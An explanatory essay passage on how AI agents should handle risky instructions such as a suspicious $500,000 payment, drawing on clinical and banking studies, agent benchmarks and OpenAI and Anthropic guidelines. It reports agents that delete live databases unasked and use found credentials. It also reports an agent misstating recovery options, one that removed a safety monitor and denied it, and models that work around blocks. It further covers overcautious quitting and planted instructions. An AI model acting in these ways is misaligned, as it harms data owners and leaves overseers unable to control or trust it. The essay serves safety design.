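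Under the usual practice, a pharmacist phoned to warn anyone who ordered both drugs, but some doctors prescribed them together anyway. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to this practice or to a "nearly hard stop", a box with a message that the computer would not process the order. Clinicians in the second group who still wanted both drugs had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option seven times.

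Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of 148 similar orders in the other group. The same team's alert about warfarin and painkillers, which only required an answer, had the intended effect 25% of the time. A block seems to be much more effective than a question, though the comparison is rough because the drugs were different.

The university's ethics board had at first doubted that it was right to deny the block to half the clinicians. After six months, the board ended the trial early because the block had delayed or prevented drug treatment that four patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, another waited three days for warfarin, a third waited one day for warfarin, and a critically ill patient missed a preventive treatment. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed.

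If clinicians had dropped blocked orders at the other group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 extra orders and caused four delays, or one for every 21 orders stopped. Strom and Schinnar could not tell whether stopping those orders justified the delays, because they had not reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

The trial's measure of success is also crude. It counted an order as dropped if the clinician didn't place it again within ten minutes, so forgetting a drug the patient needed would count as a success. But if a doctor followed the box's instructions by stopping the antibiotic and then reordered the warfarin, that may have counted as a failure. This could matter a lot, because HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 repeated orders were for warfarin. The block worked best in its first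 three months and then became steadily less effective.

Strom thought the delays probably happened because prescribers got distracted and never made the call, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The hospitals went back to having the pharmacist phone the doctor.

If an agent blocks a payment and tells a busy manager to get the owner's approval, she may forget and leave a real bill unpaid. The agent should instead hold the payment, contact the owner itself and follow up until somebody decides. The trial didn't test that combination, but it would address the cause Strom suspected.

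### Why a second check often adds little

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of the checks (1.0% of the 3,563 doses) were independent. For 92.5% of the 3,563, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

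Errors were about as common with the required double-checks as without them. The odds of an error were 11% lower with double-checks, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Because it included so few independent checks, the study provides almost no evidence on whether independent checks work.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have checked more carefully when they had a reason to, though they may have differed in other ways from nurses who didn't check.

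Earlier research doesn't settle whether double-checking reduces medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviews thirteen studies, only three of them of good quality. Of those three, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff followed the double-checking rule.

A second check catches more errors when it is independent of the first. Suppose two people each miss 40% of errors. If they check independently, 16% of errors get past both. If the second person just accepts the first one's answer nine times out of ten, 37.6% get past both, almost as many as if the first person had checked alone.

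Staff may also do only part of the check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports a simulation exercise with opioids in which participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists reasons for skipping checks, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. An owner who gets a payment approval request between two meetings has most of the same reasons to skip checks.

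It therefore makes sense to save second checks for unusual instructions. In a survey of Italian hospital units for newborns, *Medical error in neonatal units*, double-checking the preparation of only high-risk drugs detected errors better than double-checking all drugs. Each double-check at the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes. At that rate, checking all 10,000 of the invented company's payment instructions would take about 1,070 hours a year, while checking only the 509 that its detector flagged would take about 54 hours.

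The agent can also make a check more independent by choosing what the second person sees first. A message such as "The manager has confirmed this $500,000 payment to Marlow. Do you approve?" primes the owner to agree. If the agent first asks her how much the company owes Marlow, she has to find out the amount herself.

### Alerts that nobody passed on

Citigroup had two teams that should have noticed the $444 billion order. The desk that normally monitored such orders was short-staffed because of planned leave, so at 8:48, eight minutes before the trader sent the order, it handed its duties to another desk. That desk mainly monitored orders from outside clients.

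Within six seconds of the order reaching the trading system, the covering desk's screen received 284 alerts, each for a sale of more than $25 million. According to the FCA, the desk didn't pass on these alerts or the later notices that the system had suspended sales. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and were ringing other trading desks and reading the news to find the cause. After the trader had cancelled the order, a senior manager told them that their own firm had caused the fall.

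The second team looked for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, and the team waited four hours before following up.

The 284 alerts didn't stop the software, so even after a prompt warning it would have kept selling until someone intervened. An agent should put the payment on hold before it contacts anyone.

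Sending one message about the whole problem would also help. The PRA found that in the botched share transfer of May 2018, the monitoring software did not rank alerts by size or link the purchase to the matching sale, so staff worked through the alerts one at a time. If a thief splits $500,000 into a hundred transfers, the owner should get one message with the total, because a hundred messages about $5,000 each would look like routine business.

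### Whether agents ask for help

Escalation also depends on the agent recognising that it can't settle a question alone. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks. They removed or muddled three to five essential details in each. For example, a database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague for help. This was a language model that supplied a missing detail when asked about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

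The table shows how often four models solved a task in at least one of three tries.

| Model | Database, all details given | Database, had to ask | Coding, all details given | Coding, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

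These scores understate how well the agents asked about missing details, because overlooking one ruins the whole task. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of asking about each missing detail, it will ask about all four in a task only about 13% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details in the database tasks.

Trinh and colleagues therefore also score the questions themselves. Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about. Their combined score is

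2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores just 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on database tasks, 57.5%, and the worst on coding tasks, 29.9%.

The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. But in 45% of the Claude failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, the model's reasoning showed that it had identified that it was stuck, and it submitted an answer anyway.

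Agents have to investigate before they can ask good questions. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the task description, without database access, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent with the Marlow order likewise has to open the supplier's file to learn that there is a quote but no invoice.

Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. These appear to be percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three tries. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but scored a combined 24% in the original results, so the test conditions have probably changed. Even so, the best score is about twice Opus 4.6's leaderboard score.

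Training can improve a model's ability to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant or repeated ones. It became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa.

A high score on HiL-Bench is still weak evidence that an agent would escalate the $500,000 payment properly. The gaps in the benchmark's tasks stop the agent from finishing its work, whereas nothing is missing from the manager's order. The simulated colleague is also the only person available, always answers and is always right, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would realize that the manager is the wrong person to ask.

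### Handling the payment to Marlow

The company should decide in advance whom the agent contacts, and name a deputy who is prepared to decide when that person is away. The manager shouldn't be able to change these contacts alone. If the company requires the owner's approval for any supplier payment above $50,000, the agent can escalate without implying anything about the manager.

After putting the payment on hold, the agent writes to the owner at an address from the company's list:

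> I need your decision by noon tomorrow on a supplier payment. Before I show you the request, could you tell me how much we owe Marlow Packaging, and what for?

When she has answered, it sends the rest:

> The request is to pay $500,000 into a bank account that was recently added to Marlow's file. Marlow's bills are usually about $5,000, and we have always paid them into a different account. I can find a quotation for $500,000, but no invoice or order. You can approve the payment, cancel it or ask me for the documents. If you don't reply by noon tomorrow, I will cancel it.

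If the owner replies to the first message by saying she has no idea and telling the agent to ask the manager, her approval won't add much. The agent should then ask her, or someone she names, to ring Marlow before she decides.

The owner needs the payment details and the relevant documents, but not the manager's whole chat history, which may mention her health or salary. Marlow needs even less. The agent shouldn't copy in the rest of the finance team, because doing so could damage the manager's reputation if the alarm is false, or warn a dishonest colleague if it is real.

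In the message, the agent also describes what it found without guessing who is responsible. In the invented example, only 1 in 1,000 such orders is malicious. A recent change of bank details would raise the chance of malice only to about 5%, even if such changes were 50 times as common among malicious orders as among the rest. An accusation would be wrong at least 19 times out of 20, and some of the malicious orders would come from a thief using an innocent manager's account. The agent can tell whoever is in the chat that the payment is on hold for a second approval, which is true whether or not the order is malicious.

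Meanwhile, the agent can pay the other suppliers and collect documents for the owner. It shouldn't send Marlow a partial payment, edit the bank details or do anything else that depends on the disputed order. If it suspects that an invoice contains planted instructions, it should also stop using that invoice for other work.

If the owner hasn't replied after two hours, the agent should try her by phone and then contact the deputy. An out-of-office message doesn't count as an answer. If nobody has decided by noon, the agent cancels the payment and tells both the manager and the owner, so that an honest manager can start again with the invoice.

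## When to refuse, and how to combine the responses

Cancelling the $500,000 payment when nobody answers is a mild kind of refusal, because the agent tried to get an answer first. In an outright refusal, the agent declines without waiting to see whether somebody can justify the order.

### When to refuse outright

Some harms are so bad that no answer could justify them, such as publishing a former client's medical records in revenge.

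Clear evidence of malice is another good reason to refuse. A message that reads "send it before the auditors look at this account" comes much closer to clear evidence than a strange amount or a recent change of bank details, neither of which is enough. The agent should decline and tell the owner, since someone who fails to steal through the agent may try another way.

The possible loss may also be too large to risk at any realistic error rate. With the invented figures from the expected-cost comparison, refusing becomes cheaper than asking the manager once the possible loss passes about $1.3 million, or about $3.3 million if the agent also asks the owner. Averages are a poor guide, though, when a single loss could close the company. An agent shouldn't erase the only copy of a customer database on one person's word, even if the order is almost certainly proper.

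Finally, there may be nobody independent to ask. In a one-person business, the owner gives the orders and is the only person who can approve them. A supplier or a bank can sometimes confirm the instruction instead. If neither can answer in time and the action can't be undone, the agent should decline.

### What a refusal costs

A refusal blocks proper work whenever the agent's suspicion is wrong. At the invented company, all but 9 of about 509 flagged payments were proper.

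A refusal may not stop a bad payment for long either. The manager can still pay through the bank's website, where she won't learn that Marlow has sent only a quotation. If the agent refuses too often, she may stop using it for payments or switch to a less careful one. The closest evidence is that many Claude Code users switched off permission prompts, but they were tired of questions about the agent's commands, not of refusals.

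The company also learns nothing about what went wrong from a flat refusal. The manager who typed two extra zeros doesn't find out that she did, and a thief learns only to try a smaller amount. If the agent asks a question instead, it can get an invoice, a puzzled reply or a suspicious silence, any of which helps it tell a mistake from a theft. An agent that does refuse should therefore say what it hasn't done and how an honest person can proceed, such as by sending the invoice to the owner.

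### Agents with permission to quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers let an agent give up. They tested 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model simulates tools such as software for banking, medical records and door locks. The users in these tasks mean no harm but leave out something important.

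Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit in certain situations, such as when it couldn't rule out harm from any of its possible actions or needed more information to act safely.

On a scale from 0 to 3, permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. The requirement to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Results varied widely between models.

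| Model | Tasks it quit when required to | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The small average loss of helpfulness is a little misleading. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open models gained about 0.04 in helpfulness, but most of them hardly ever quit, so their scores are weak evidence of how quitting affects helpfulness.

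GPT-5 quit a sixth as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, yet it was nearly as safe and far more helpful. A capable agent can apparently avoid much of the danger without quitting.

The scoring favoured quitting. The judge, another language model, gave full marks for safety to any agent that took no risky action, so an agent that quit at once was almost certain to score well. The test also had no matching set of safe tasks, so it can't show how much legitimate work these instructions would block. They could block a lot, since GPT-4o completed hardly any safe tasks in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's experiment after a written request to be careful.

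Quitting in this study could also be closer to a request for clarification than a refusal. In one example, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address in a saved note, but the note contains two addresses. The ordinary agent picks the first. The agent with permission to quit notices the problem but still picks the first. The agent with orders to quit stops and asks the user which address is right. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse tool and suggest training agents to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task.

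Their evidence is good support for telling an agent when it must stop, but weaker support for refusing the $500,000 payment, because the manager's order is complete.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) publicly sets out how the company's models should behave. It tells a model to lean towards asking the user before any action with significant downsides if the instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, if the user might have made an error such as leaving out "not", or if it is unclear where the text came from. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back.

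OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organized it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

One of the new examples, described in Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), closely resembles the Marlow case. An agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one if the bank details have changed. More generally, when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should ask or state its assumption instead of silently deciding. Asking in the chat still wouldn't stop a thief who was using the manager's account.

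日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the new Model Spec with the August version, gives another example. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little. Ordering the cake straight away and flatly refusing both break the rules.

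The revision also lets users set aside the rule on side effects with an explicit instruction. The rule requires the user's explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden them far more than the request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. In August it was at the "root" level, which no instruction can override, and it is now at the "user" level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, but includes an AI model's response that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do.

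A thief who gets into a manager's account could tell the agent to stop asking questions. Developers' instructions outrank users' instructions, so a company should put its payment rules in the developer's instructions and enforce the most important ones in software.

Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to take special care with destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. Claude should also avoid needless questions and keep working on other things while it waits for an answer. It should check important approvals against other information and be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. This guidance applies directly to instructions sent from a stolen account.

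| Question | Model Spec, October 2026 | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible or costly actions | Ask or state the assumption, and get specific permission for large side effects | Pause before destructive actions and look for reversible choices |
| Unclear instructions | Consider what the person means, and check if it matters | Look for the most plausible meaning, and ask if the ambiguity is real |
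| Raising concerns | Point out what the person may have overlooked, but leave the decision to them | Voice the concern, suggest alternatives or ask for further authorization |
| Declining | A few absolute limits, with a warning against paternalism elsewhere | A few absolute limits, plus freedom to decline openly as a conscientious objector |

The two companies want much the same behaviour in most cases. Both want the model to consider the purpose behind an instruction, to speak up before serious harm and not to resist human oversight. Both regard needless refusal as a failure.

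OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on what the model should do when a person has heard the warning and still insists. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's position as warning people about a bad idea and then letting them go ahead. Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's choices about their own affairs, but gives it more room to decline work it considers wrong. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends the stricter chain of command, arguing that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society. That approach gives the model less room to decline when the rules have missed something, while Anthropic's makes it harder for a company to predict what the agent will do.

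Neither document settles how a model should handle the $500,000 payment. The manager asked for the payment, so it isn't clearly a side effect, and the model still has to judge whether the order is unusual enough to question. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A company that uses either developer's models has to supply its own threshold and list of people to contact.

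It also can't assume a model will follow the document. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

### Three instructions from start to finish

The agent doesn't yet know what prompted the instruction, so it always starts the same way. It puts the action on hold, checks the records it can access, and then asks a question that an honest person, a confused person and a thief would probably answer differently.

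**A payment with extra zeros.** The agent holds the $500,000 payment and finds the quotation and the changed bank details, but no invoice. Because the details have changed, it rings the manager on her old number and asks how much Marlow is owed. If she says $5,000, the extra zeros were a mistake, but the agent still shouldn't pay until somebody has checked the new account with Marlow. If she says $500,000, the agent asks her for the invoice and passes the decision to the owner. A daily cap limits the loss if all these checks fail.

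**An order to erase a live customer database.** An engineer tells the agent to wipe the customer database and rebuild it. The agent finds that customers have changed 212 records in the past hour and that the latest backup is from 2 am. It replies:

> I haven't erased anything. This is the live database, and customers changed 212 records in the past hour. The latest backup is from 2 am, so erasing the database would lose every change since then. Did you mean the test database?

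An engineer who thought she was working on the test copy will correct herself at once when the agent asks her to confirm. If she instead believes that a new system already holds all the data, the agent can compare the two. If it finds 41,200 records in the old database and 38,900 in the new one, she would have a reason to change her mind. Someone who has stolen her account will insist, as will an engineer who is angry with her employer, so a second engineer has to approve the erasure.

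Even after approval, the agent should keep a recoverable copy for a month, unless the company has a legal duty to destroy the data. In that case, the second engineer's check has to be more thorough, since nobody can undo the erasure. If the order also covers the backups and nobody can explain why, the agent should refuse, because rebuilding a database doesn't require destroying them.

**A mass message from an account that may be stolen.** Someone using the marketing director's account from an unfamiliar device tells the agent to email 40,000 customers and ask them to confirm their card details tonight through a link.

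For an ordinary announcement, the agent could send 100 emails first and wait an hour for complaints. Here, 100 fraudulent emails could cost 100 customers their savings, so the agent should send none, ring the director on her old number and alert whoever handles security. If the link leads to a site the company doesn't control, the agent should refuse even if the director confirms, since she can't accept the risk on the customers' behalf.

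A delay can also do harm. If the message warns that the company's heaters may catch fire, customers are in danger until it arrives. In that case, the agent should call several authorized people at once and have the emails ready to send as soon as one of them confirms the recall.

The table shows where each case should end once the cause is known.

| Cause | Payment | Database | Mass message |
|---|---|---|---|
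| Slip | Pay the correct amount after checking the account | Wipe the test database instead | Send to the intended list, such as 12 colleagues |
| Mistake | Cancel, and offer to draft an order for the machinery | Finish copying the missing records first | Correct the message before anyone gets it |
| Stolen account | Cancel, and hold all payments to the new bank account | Refuse, and ask the company to block the login | Refuse, and alert the security contact |
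| Planted text | Ignore the planted line and check the real bill | Refuse, and report the document | Refuse, and report the document |
| Hostile principal | Leave the decision to the owner | Refuse unless an independent engineer approves | Refuse, and tell another authorized person |
| Proper order | Pay in full once the owner approves | Erase after approval, with a copy if the law allows | Send, in batches if time allows |

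A cautious agent will sometimes delay the legitimate order in the last row. The delay is tolerable if the agent can let the order proceed within minutes of getting a good answer.

### Deletions that were the agent's fault

Two well-known database deletions are a useful check on this sequence, because questioning the person's instruction wouldn't have prevented either of them.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database while dealing with a routine problem in a test environment. By his account, the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated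 file, and the deletion also destroyed the backups stored with the database.

Neither man had asked for a deletion, so an agent that checked their instructions for extra zeros, odd targets or signs of theft would have found nothing wrong. The fault lay in the agents' later actions and in the systems that allowed them.

Some controls protect against both an agent that acts without orders and an engineer who gives the wrong order. One is to have the database reject any erasure that a second engineer hasn't approved. Another is to keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work. A better confirmation message helps only when the agent decides to ask.

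### Combining the controls

No single control covers every cause, so a company needs several. For Marlow's payment, a fixed rule flags the unusual amount, and the agent looks for the invoice. The manager may catch her own slip, and the owner may catch the manager's mistake. The cap limits the damage if all of these checks fail. An automated check of the agent's tool calls, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, covers actions that nobody ordered.

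Commercial products already combine controls in this way. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users can write rules for what the agents may do, and a separate check that runs before the agents act.

Adding controls helps much less if they tend to fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of wrong payments. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of wrong payments get past all three. But suppose 5% of wrong payments come from a thief who has edited the supplier's file, and all three checks rely on that file. If each check still misses 20% overall, about 5.4% of wrong payments get past all three. A fourth check that uses the same file would lower this only to about 5.1%, but one phone call to the number in an old contract might catch most of the remaining wrong payments.

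Several of the controls for the Marlow payment could share a weakness like this:

- The agent, the automated check and the owner may all read the same altered file.
- Two language models with similar training may misread the same document.
- The manager and the owner may both trust a summary in which the agent has made an error.
- A thief with an administrator's password may be able to change the cap, the contact list and the alerts.

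Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that an agent and its checker may make related errors even when they are separate, especially now that AI models write both. Their work concerns checks on whether an agent has finished a task properly, but the flaws they describe could easily affect payment controls too.

A check is flawed if it passes when the thing it should examine is missing. A rule that blocks a payment if it differs from the invoice may let the $500,000 through when there is no invoice, so the rule should also require an invoice. A check is also flawed if it relies on a value supplied by whoever it is checking. Comparing a payment with the bank details on file is useless if the thief entered those details.

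Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own catalogue that could pass bad work in this way, all in released code that had passed review. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 deliberate defects in the test. The researchers then tried new kinds of defect, and the checks missed 23.3%. Likewise, a company that keeps testing its controls with amounts that have two extra zeros will learn little about how they handle a stolen account.

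Repeated attempts weaken a check too. If a check accepts a bad action 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries ten different versions has a 40% chance of getting one through. The software should therefore count related attempts together and refer them to a person after the first few.

An agent must also be unable to remove the controls placed on it. According to Constantin, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A monitor is harder to remove if it runs on a separate system, under credentials the agent doesn't have.

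### What to measure

A company can judge its controls by how many harmful instructions the agent carries out, how many proper ones it interrupts, how much time people lose and what happens after a denial. Using only one of these measures is misleading, since an agent that refuses everything carries out no harmful instructions but also interrupts every proper one.

Real harmful instructions are too rare to show reliably how often an agent carries them out. If a company gets ten wrong payment orders in a year and catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Planting test orders that can't move real money would be better. After 300 of these without a miss, the limit falls to about 1% for the kinds of error tested. The company should report slips, mistakes and malice separately, because a good record on extra zeros could hide a complete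 failure to catch thieves. It should also record the money lost, since missing one $500,000 theft is worse than missing twenty small overpayments.

To measure how often the agent interrupts proper instructions, the company should pair each planted order with a similar but harmless one, such as a real $500,000 bill with an invoice and an approved purchase order. It should count short delays separately from work that people abandoned. In the hospital trial in Philadelphia, the harm was to a few patients who waited days for treatment, and reporting only the average delay would have hidden them.

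**Time lost** includes the minutes the manager spends answering questions, the minutes the owner spends on approvals, and the supplier's wait for its money. A company should give the longest waits as much attention as the typical one. It should also record how often each question changes the outcome.

Some models have retried actions after a person or a safeguard blocked them. A test can deny the agent a harmless action and record whether it stops and reports the denial, asks for permission or looks for another way to do it. Splitting a payment, using another account's password and handing the job to a second agent should all count as failures, even if the amount is small. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's revised rules also prohibit its models from getting around restrictions by delegating.

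The company should also watch what people do after a denial. If managers often respond to a hold by making the same payment directly through the bank, the agent's records will wrongly show that a loss was prevented. Comparing the agent's cancelled payments with the following week's bank statement would reveal these cases and show which cancelled payments were real bills.
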